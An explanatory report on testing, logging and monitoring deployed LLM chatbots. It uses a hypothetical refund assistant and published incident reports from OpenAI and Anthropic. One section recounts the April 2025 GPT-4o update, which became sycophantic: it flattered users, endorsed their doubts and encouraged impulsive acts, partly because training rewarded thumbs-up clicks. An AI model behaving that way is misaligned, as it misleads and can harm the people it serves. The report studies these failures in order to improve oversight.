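# Testing, logging and monitoring chatbots built on large language models after release

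## What a deployed chatbot is and why its failures raise no error

A deployed chatbot is a conversational product in real use. People use it to ask a shop about a return, a clinic about an appointment, a city about a permit or an employer about leave, and it answers in ordinary language. Many chatbots now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. The operator, the organisation that runs the chatbot, has to find out whether the answers are good and whether they have got worse since last month. This is harder than for most software, because a chatbot can give a wrong answer while every part of it runs normally.

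A deployed chatbot has several parts besides the model. The operator writes a *system prompt*, instructions that go to the model with every conversation and that users normally do not see. Operators usually want answers based on their own documents, so many chatbots include *retrieval*, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Some also have *tools*, ordinary software that the model can call to look up an order or make a payment. The user sees only the interface, typically a chat window.

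### One question, there and back

Suppose a retailer runs a refund assistant. The retailer's policy document allows returns within 30 days of delivery. A retrieval step searches that document and the shop's other help pages, and a tool can refund the customer's card. A customer writes that a kettle arrived seven weeks ago and is still in its box, and asks whether they can return it.

The chat window sends the message to the retailer's server. The server searches the help pages for a few passages that resemble the question. It then assembles one long piece of text, with the system prompt at the top, followed by the passages, the conversation so far and the new message, and sends it to the model. The model produces a reply a fragment at a time. If the output contains a request to use the refund tool, the server runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Once the model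 produces a reply with no such request, the chat window displays it.

The correct reply is no. Suppose the assistant instead says that the customer has 90 days and offers to start the return. The search may have returned last winter's holiday terms, or the server may have left the passage with the 30-day rule out of the few it selected. The model may also have received the rule and produced "90" anyway. In each case, the server reports success, and the reply arrives in the usual time with perfect grammar. If the customer accepts, the refund tool receives a valid order number and amount and issues the refund.

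A *silent failure* is a wrong or harmful answer that produces no software error. Web engineers knew about such failures long before language models. Servers label each response with a status code, such as 200 for success or 500 for an internal fault. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, classes a 200 response with the wrong content as an implicit error, which only end-to-end tests can detect. Silent failures are common in chatbots. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts the ways these products fail into fifteen kinds, many of which give no signal. For example, an early instruction can drop out of an overlong conversation without any error, a perfectly formatted reply can break a business rule, and a confident tone can lead people to skip a check they would otherwise have made. The list does not show which kinds occur most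 often.

In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, although another page of the site ruled out applications after travel. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation also took place before ChatGPT's release, so the case shows who is liable for a chatbot's wrong statement but little about language models.

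### Testing, evaluation, logging, monitoring, observability

These terms overlap in practice, and Google warns that even monitoring engineers don't share a uniform vocabulary. The example of the refund assistant's wrong answer helps distinguish the terms.

*Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs and checking whether the output meets a pass condition, usually before a change reaches users. The retailer's tests might include the question "How long do I have to return something?" and fail any reply that gives a period other than 30 days. The chatbot can pass this test and still get the kettle question wrong the next day, since that question is worded differently and involves a gap of seven weeks.

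*Evaluation* is the broader practice of measuring how good the answers are. It produces a number, such as the share of refund answers in a sample that give the wrong period. If that share is 4%, someone has to decide whether 4% is tolerable. What to measure depends on the product. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was seeking comments on a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, as the standards body ANSI reported in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

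*Logging* is record-keeping. A good log of the kettle conversation contains the customer's message, the passages the search returned, the reply and any call to the refund tool. The log raises no alarm by itself, so the 90-day figure can go unnoticed for months until a person or a program checks the log.

Google defines *monitoring* as collecting, processing, aggregating and displaying real-time quantitative data about a system. The retailer's charts of traffic, response times and error codes would not change on the day of the wrong answer. Monitoring catches the wrong answer only if it includes a measure that the answer affects, such as the number of refunds on orders older than 30 days.

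*Observability* is a property of the system and its records. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records, describes it as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it, including questions about problems nobody foresaw. The retailer has it if, on the morning of the first complaint, an engineer can pull up every conversation since Tuesday that mentioned 90 days and see which passages were in the model's input each time. Observability is limited with a language model, because the records may show that the 30-day rule was in the input and the reply still gave 90 days, but they will contain no further step that explains why.

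### What counts as a failure when the output is prose

Reliability has a settled definition in software engineering. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1990s handbook on the subject, defines it as the chance that a program will run without a failure for a given length of time in a given environment. *Software reliability*, a University of Washington teaching slide, gives the example of a system with a reliability of 0.96 when an expert uses it for a week, which means a 4% chance of at least one failure that week.

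The length of the period matters a great deal. If a refund assistant gets one conversation in a thousand wrong and handles 2,000 a week, its chance of a week without errors is about 14% (0.999 to the power of 2,000), assuming the errors are independent. A failure rate per conversation is more useful, and Lyu allows for it because program runs can stand in for time. For a chatbot, the environment is mostly what people ask. Engineers describe it with an *operational profile*, a list of the things users do with a system and how often they do each. After Christmas, the refund assistant's profile shifts towards questions about unwanted gifts and missing receipts, so a figure from October no longer describes its reliability.

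Lyu defines a failure as the user perceiving that the program has ceased to deliver the expected service. This definition is hard to apply to a chatbot because a user may not notice a wrong answer and may complain about a correct one. The customer with the kettle thinks the service is excellent. Moffatt bought two tickets because of the chatbot's answer and learned only later, from Air Canada's staff, that it was wrong. A customer who is correctly told "no, the limit is 30 days" may complain. Lyu also allows failures to be judged against a specification, and the policy document can serve as one for the return period. But no specification covers everything that can go wrong in a paragraph of prose. A reply might give the right period but omit the exception for faulty goods, be correct but curt, or send the customer to a phone line when the chatbot could have answered. The operator has to decide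 in writing which of these cases are failures before counting them, and two operators with identical logs could decide differently and report different reliability.

Consistency is easier to define, but a consistent system can still be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, study agents, which are models that act through tools, as the refund assistant does in a small way. They split reliability into consistency, robustness to altered conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning that failures do limited damage. To measure consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. An assistant that gives every customer 90 days is therefore perfectly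 consistent. This kind of consistency is still useful, because a fault that appears every time is much easier to find than one that appears in every fortieth conversation.

### What site reliability engineering offers

Chatbot operators can borrow a good deal from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline that Google and others developed for keeping large online services running.

Its main tool is the *service-level objective*, a numerical target for the service. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of 99% of one kind of request completing in under 100 milliseconds. Since no service meets such a target all the time, the shortfall that the target permits is treated as an *error budget*. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service aims to answer 99.999% of queries successfully each quarter, so its budget is a failure rate of 0.001%. An incident that fails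 0.0002% of the quarter's queries uses a fifth of that budget. While budget remains, developers may release new versions. When it runs out, they pause releases and work on testing and repair. The scheme is appealing because developers who want speed and engineers who want stability argue over one number that both agreed on beforehand.

In a *staged rollout*, the team first sends a small share of the traffic to a new version and increases that share only if the measures stay acceptable. After a failure, the team holds an *incident review* to reconstruct what happened and look for root causes, which are defects whose repair gives confidence that the same failure will not happen again in the same way.

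All of this depends on counting failures, but a standard SRE count misses wrong answers. Suppose the refund assistant handles 20,000 requests a day with a target of 99.9% success, which allows 20 failures. If it wrongly promises 500 customers 90 days for a refund, the server logs 500 successes and none of the error budget is used. Google says correctness matters for every system but is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet", because it tends to be a property of the data rather than the infrastructure. That division of labour is sensible for a photo store or a search index. But a chatbot's answer depends on the model, the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's wording together, and quite possibly nobody in the organisation is responsible for whether it is correct.

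The retailer could set an objective for correctness, for example that no more than one refund answer in 500 may state the wrong refund period. The arithmetic of error budgets would work just as well. But a person or program would have to read and judge the answers, and the budget would be no more reliable than those judgements.

### Three assumptions that stop holding

Ordinary software testing depends on three assumptions. None is perfectly true even of ordinary programs, but they hold well enough for engineers to rely on.

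Language models commonly vary their output for identical input, so a test that passes today may fail tomorrow even if nobody changes the code. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61% of a set of retail customer-service tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had carried the same independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. The failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, with the model completing some tasks nearly every time and others only by luck. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o, but the difference still matters to anyone writing tests, because a single pass doesn't show whether the model can repeat it reliably.

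Testers also assume that a program can check the answer, as when a test of a tax calculator compares one number with another. But the refund assistant can be right in many ways, such as "you have thirty days", "the window closed three weeks ago" or "I'm afraid it's too late for this one". A reply can also contain the correct figure and still be wrong, as in "under our 30-day policy you have 90 days". The policy document provides a *ground truth*, a verified right answer, for the return period, but for much of what customers ask, no ground truth exists or it arrives late. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, that without high-quality reference data, evaluators often have no reliable way to decide whether an output is correct.

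The remaining assumption, that a change has local effects, can fail in a chatbot because instructions, passages and conversation all enter the model as one text. A programmer who repairs the currency conversion in conventional software does not expect the delivery dates to change, and can trace which parts of the code depend on which. In a chatbot, a line in the system prompt that asks for a warmer tone may also make the assistant more likely to grant exceptions. A new version of the model can alter every answer at once. Vinay counts regressions after such updates among the main difficulties of running these products, along with cost-saving measures such as shortening the input or falling back on a cheaper model, which can lower accuracy without setting off any alert. Conventional software does not wear out, and IEEE's *Software Reliability* traces any failure to a fault present in the code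 since it was written. A chatbot's answers can get worse when the supplier replaces the model, even if the retailer's own code has no such faults and has not changed.

### NIST's six kinds of monitoring

Testing before release is not enough, so much depends on what the operator does afterward. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, of a system that is at least partly in operation. This covers much more than Google's real-time data. Under NIST's definition, an employee who reads a hundred conversations every Friday is monitoring the system.

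The report derives six categories from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the refund assistant.

| Category | What it measures | A question about the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Do the replies still give 30 days? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure maintains its level of service | Do replies arrive within a few seconds, and does the refund tool respond? |
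| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's dealings with the system | Do customers come away knowing whether they can return the item? |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Can a customer talk the assistant into a refund that the policy forbids? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Do the replies respect consumers' legal rights over faulty goods? |
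| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Do wrongful refusals fall mostly on customers who write the language poorly? |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and the 90-day answer belongs to at least three of them: the assistant no longer works as intended, the customer leaves misinformed, and the retailer may be liable for what its website told a buyer. Conventional tools are best suited to operational monitoring, which would have shown nothing wrong. On functionality, the report's long list of gaps and barriers suggests that practitioners worry less about what to monitor than about which methods and tools to use. A retailer knows that its assistant should say 30 days, but it has difficulty noticing the conversations where the assistant didn't, among thousands that are polite and fluent.

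## Quality regressions that tests missed: three published incident reports

A *regression* is a loss of quality caused by a change to the system. If the retailer edits its system prompt on Tuesday and the refund assistant starts promising a 90-day return period that afternoon, that is a regression, and the retailer can fix it by restoring Monday's prompt. In an *outage*, the service stops or returns errors. *Drift* is a change over time in what users ask, what the system answers or what counts as a right answer, and it can happen even if the operator doesn't change the chatbot. If the retailer cuts its return period to 14 days and nobody updates the help pages, an assistant that still says 30 days is now wrong.

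A team can look for a regression by running the same test questions before and after a change. Those questions do little to detect drift in what customers ask, because the chatbot may still answer the old ones well. When a supplier makes its model worse by changing it, that is a regression for the supplier but looks like drift in the answers to the retailer, which has changed nothing.

Outages are noticed quickly. On 16 June 2026, around 10% of requests to several Claude models from the US company Anthropic began to fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) lists the start at 17:23 UTC, the first public notice six minutes later and the end at 19:20. OpenAI reports that an outage on 10 February 2026 lasted about 105 minutes, when demand from paying ChatGPT users exceeded the capacity of one group of servers. In both cases, failed requests produced errors that a program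 could count.

A regression usually produces no such errors. In its advice to teams that build agents, Anthropic writes that regressions often surface when users report that the product feels worse after a change, and that a team without evaluations is "flying blind". OpenAI and Anthropic both had many evaluations when the following regressions reached their users.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

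OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its replies were geared towards pleasing the user. Besides flattering people, they endorsed doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a longer account.

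OpenAI makes such updates partly by having the model write replies, scoring them with several *reward signals*, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and combined it with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favour an agreeable reply. The company did not publish an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so this explanation is still its best guess.

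Before the release, OpenAI scored the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, which it calls offline evaluation. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, giving some users the new version and comparing the results with those of the old one. It looked at clicks, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

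The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on tests explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good test results and decided to release the model.

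The A/B test was a poor basis for overruling the testers because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had just made the same kind of click a reward signal in training, so the test that the model passed was partly a measure of the user approval it had been trained to win.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days.

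The company then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. Neither statement gives the share of sycophantic replies before and after the change, or the number of people in the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the tests missed.

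### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

Google's handbook leaves the correctness of answers largely outside the duties of the engineers who run the servers. This division can suit a language model badly. In the summer of 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers were enough to make Claude's answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's own account, traces complaints about the answers to three bugs that overlapped in time. The company was running Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needed its own software.

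The first bug was in routing. From 5 August, initially about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer *context window*, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* confirms.

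These percentages count misrouted requests, many of which may still have received a decent answer. But the routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, their follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer on Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests.

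The output-corruption bug began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear. Users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and programmers found obvious syntax errors in their code. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

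The remaining bug affected how a server turns the model's calculations into words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or a piece of one, and the server draws one of the more likely tokens at random. To find these quickly, Anthropic used an approximate *top-k* operation, which returns the *k* most probable tokens but by design allows some mistakes near the bottom of that list. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the operation drop the most probable token. Suppose the refund assistant is about to state the return period and the model gives "30" a probability of 95%. If the operation drops "30", the server draws from the tokens that share the remaining 5%, and the customer reads some other number.

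Anthropic's engineers had accidentally hidden this fault in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. On 26 August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The fault was very hard to study because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

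Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not show the decline that users were describing. McAllister's explanation is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the finished task can pass despite a bad step along the way. A fault is even harder to detect when it affects few requests. If a team sends 500 test questions through the live service while 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about four reach a wrong server. If two of those still get a correct answer, the score falls by about 0.4 percentage points. A test on a correctly configured server would not detect the routing fault.

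Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when and how engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. This protected users, but it also kept engineers from the conversations they needed to identify and reproduce the bugs. Users' complaints seemed to contradict one another because each bug caused different symptoms and affected a different mix of models and platforms. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing.

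People outside Anthropic raised the alarm. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and that many suspected the company had secretly swapped or throttled its models. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand. On 9 September, it thanked users on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), for reports that had helped to isolate the bugs, and described the routing problem as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true of most of August, but customers could not have told from the notice that the share had peaked at 16%.

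Public complaints are still only a rough measure of quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts around model releases, found that talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1, and linked the rise to a bug in that model that Anthropic had acknowledged. One user quoted in the study insisted that the answers were still poor after the company had closed its incidents. That user may have been right, since several bugs were live at different times, but counting opinions cannot confirm it.

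Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on 18 September. It replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, arranged to run them continuously on the live service, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck that there seemed to be no unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code) and that Anthropic's remedies relied so heavily on evaluations. His criticism has some merit, because a program can check whether the most probable token survived the top-k operation, or whether a request reached the right kind of server, without judging the quality of the text.

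### Anthropic's Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is a coding agent that reads and edits a programmer's files. It is more complex than most customer-service chatbots, but its faults in the spring of 2026 are relevant because they arose in the product layer, the software between the user and the model. In any deployed chatbot, this layer sets options, stores the conversation and adds the system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three separate changes in this layer. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected.

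On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default *reasoning effort*, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it replies, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had already shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much the drop in intelligence would matter to users. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

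The fault that followed on 26 March was an ordinary programming error. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that at each turn the model can see why it took its earlier steps. Anthropic also keeps recent input in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a period of inactivity that input is removed, and the server must process the whole history again. The engineers therefore decided to clear the old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, but their code cleared it on every later turn of that session. Claude kept working while losing track of why it was doing what it did. Users reported that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Some also used up their allowance unusually fast, probably because each deletion meant that the next request could not use the cache.

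This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The error appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which quick automated tests are unlikely to simulate. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One, a change to how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. A refund assistant could have a similar fault, such as losing the order details when a customer returns to the chat after more than an hour.

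On 16 April, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to run *ablations*, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one evaluation, the line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. A loss of that size is easy to miss in a small test suite, where chance alone can move the score by as much. The result shows that an instruction about length can affect the quality of the work, but Anthropic did not publish the other scores or identify the evaluation, so it is hard to judge what the drop meant for a typical user.

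Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes an audit published by an outsider, Stella Laurenzo. It covered 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code before editing it towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. InfoQ judges that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic gave, though Anthropic did not confirm every claim.

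The audit's method is also useful because it doesn't require judging whether each piece of code is correct. Laurenzo only had to count how often the agent read before it wrote. A retailer with good records could likewise count how often its assistant consulted the policy before stating a period. A drop in such a count is limited evidence of a regression, because the agent may also read less when its users give it different work.

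Another user reported on Reddit that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user built a workaround that seemed to improve the results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The support is weak because the workaround addressed five behaviours at once and the user reported no controlled comparison.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers have, and to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make a model less intelligent would also go through a trial period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

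### Other reports, and what never gets published

OpenAI's Codex team, which makes a rival coding agent, investigated similar complaints in October 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) reported several small causes rather than one large one. These included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made replies switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team's most productive step was to improve the feedback command so that an engineer could trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the answer.

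The Codex team's investigation missed a fault that the outside developer johnzfitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security routine silently removed settings that some users' software needed, so their programs ran on slow substitutes. One benchmark took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239. The fault shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings, and OpenAI accepted the repair on 9 January 2026, 100 days after release.

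A regression can also build up over several models without failing a test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175%. One optional personality, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", because a reward signal in its training had favoured metaphors with creatures. The habit then spread to replies without that personality. Counting a word is easy, but someone first has to suspect that word. In this case, the suspicion came from complaints about an overfamiliar tone and from a researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins.

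Later admissions were much shorter. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex acknowledged on X on 15 May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 over the previous 48 hours, and said the next day that they were fixed. The opening notice of OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), dated 27 October, mentions a potential issue and gives no cause.

Few companies publish full reports, and the detailed ones here come from two large suppliers of models, which have the engineers to trace a fault through every layer. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*. None of the reports come from shops, clinics or public offices that run chatbots. Companies wrote these accounts after loud public complaint, so the reports were almost bound to show users noticing the faults. Companies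 rarely publish reports on regressions that tests catch before release, and they can't report those that nobody notices. The reports therefore show that serious faults can pass extensive testing, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The durations below run from introduction to repair and don't indicate severity. For example, the routing bug affected only a small share of requests for its first 24 days. The brevity instruction was in place for the shortest time, partly because Anthropic was already investigating other complaints when it released the instruction.

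| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days | Signal that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 | Early use and user feedback after release; some testers had felt uneasy before it |
| Claude routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025; rollout complete 18 September | 30; 44 to full rollout | User complaints, which jumped on 29 August |
| Claude output corruption | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 | User complaints |
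| Claude top-k error | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | 10; 18 | User complaints |
| Claude Code effort default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 | User complaints about lower intelligence |
| Claude Code loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 | User reports of forgetfulness and repetition |
| Claude Code brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 | A broader evaluation suite, run because of user complaints |

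## What a conversation log must contain, and what it may not keep

Laurenzo could audit Claude Code from outside because the program had saved every tool call in its session files. Anyone investigating a wrong answer depends on what the system recorded at the time, because other evidence soon disappears as staff edit the system prompt, help pages change and suppliers retire old models. But a chatbot's log contains whatever customers typed, which can include illnesses, debts and home addresses, and privacy law limits how much of that an operator may keep.

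### Logs, spans and traces

The simplest log is a text file that a program adds a line to whenever something happens. A *structured log* divides each entry into named fields, such as a time, a conversation number and a prompt version. This lets an engineer find every reply since Tuesday that used version 38 of the prompt, without reading the whole log.

A *span* is the record of one step, such as a search of the help pages or a call to the model. It has a name, a start time, an end time and fields that describe the step. A *trace* links all the spans for one answer. Every span includes the trace's identifier, and most also include the identifier of the step that started them, so software can draw the trace as a tree. A conversation with five answers has five traces, which share a conversation identifier.

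The parts of a chatbot often run on different machines, and sometimes at different companies. Their log entries can be joined into one trace only if each part passes the identifier on to the next. Participants in NIST's workshops found this difficult, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to operational monitoring.

### What an investigator needs to know

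It is better for an operator to start from what someone will have to find out after a complaint than to save everything, because storage costs money and every extra field may hold personal data.

The log must contain the customer's message and the reply in full, along with every tool call and its result, so that anyone reading it later can tell what happened. The tool results are needed because the assistant may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the tool call failed. Many chatbots also have a *filter*, a program that checks messages or replies and can block or change them. The log must include the filter's decisions, because otherwise a blocked reply looks like a refusal by the model.

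They will also want to reproduce the answer, which requires the exact versions of the model, the system prompt, the tools and the *document index*, the searchable copy of the help pages that retrieval draws on. They also need the *sampling settings*, which control how the server picks each token. At a low *temperature* the server nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a higher one it picks others more often. Some suppliers accept a *seed*, a number meant to fix the random choices, but reusing it only makes the same result more likely.

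An engineer needs the input and output of each step logged separately to find the component at fault. If the search returned the wrong page, the search or the page needs repair. If it returned the right page but the reply contradicts it, the engineer should look at the model and the prompt. Time and cost can also help, since a slow reply may have involved a retry and an unusually cheap one may have come from a fallback model.

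The outcome for the customer is the hardest thing to record, because the evidence arrives later and in other systems. A thumbs-up may come within seconds, but a customer may take a few days to get in touch again about the same order and several months to dispute a payment. Unless the payment system and the call centre store the conversation identifier, someone will have to match the records by order number and date.

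The table lists the resulting fields, with invented values for the conversation about the kettle.

| Field | Example | What is difficult or impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and turn identifiers | Conversation 4471, turn 1 | Putting messages in order and connecting them with a later complaint |
| Model version | The dated name that the supplier returned | Checking whether the errors began with a new model |
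| System prompt version | 38 | Rerunning the request with that day's instructions |
| Document index version | Build of 12 January | Searching the help pages as they stood |
| Tool version | Refund tool 5 | Distinguishing a changed rule in the tool from a bad request by the model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed | Repeating the request with the same degree of randomness |
| Retrieved passages | Page name, rank, score and full text | Distinguishing a search error from a model error |
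| Tool calls and results | Refund of £35 requested and accepted | Establishing what the assistant did, whatever it told the customer |
| Filter decisions | Reply checked and passed | Explaining a blocked or altered reply |
| Latency and cost | 2.3 seconds, half a penny | Noticing retries and fallbacks |
| Feedback | Thumbs-up | Learning how the customer saw the answer |
| Hand-over to a person | None | Counting the conversations that staff had to finish |
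| Later outcome | Refund outside policy, found on 2 February | Discovering a wrong answer that pleased the customer |

The operator can store each version of a long system prompt once and log only its version number in each record, provided that nobody edits a stored version afterwards.

### A trace of the 90-day answer

Suppose the conversation took place on 14 January. On 2 February, an accounts clerk notices a refund for a kettle that the customer had owned for seven weeks. The engineer looks up the conversation and finds this trace for the assistant's first reply.

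| Span | Time taken | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Search the help pages | 0.2 s | "Holiday returns" ranked first and "Returns policy" second, with the text of both |
| Call the model | 1.9 s | Model name, prompt version 38, temperature, full input, and a reply that gives the customer 90 days |
| Filter the reply | 0.1 s | Checks for abuse and card numbers, both passed |

In the next turn the customer accepts, the model requests the refund and the tool issues it.

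The engineer works backwards from the refund. The tool did what the model requested, and the filter had no rule about return periods. The model's input contained the policy page with its 30-day limit, so the search had found the right rule. But the input also contained a holiday page that gave 90 days for orders from the previous winter, and the model applied those terms to the kettle. The engineer compares version 38 of the system prompt with version 37 and finds that the instruction to ignore seasonal terms outside their dates is missing. A colleague had deleted it on 13 January to shorten the prompt.

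To test this explanation, the engineer reruns the model call 20 times with the recorded input, and 13 of the replies give 90 days. All 20 replies give 30 days when the engineer uses version 37 of the prompt, or keeps version 38 but removes the holiday page. Either fixing the prompt or removing the page would have prevented the error, and the retailer should probably do both, since an expired page can cause other errors. The engineer can also search the log for other conversations with version 38 and the holiday page in the input, to find other customers who may have received the wrong answer.

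Suppose the log contained the names of the retrieved pages but not their text. The website team deleted the holiday page on 22 January, so the engineer could read only the policy page, which lists 30 days. The engineer could easily conclude that the model had invented the 90-day figure and spend a week comparing models. Nobody would learn that expired pages can stay in the index, and next winter's terms could cause the same error.

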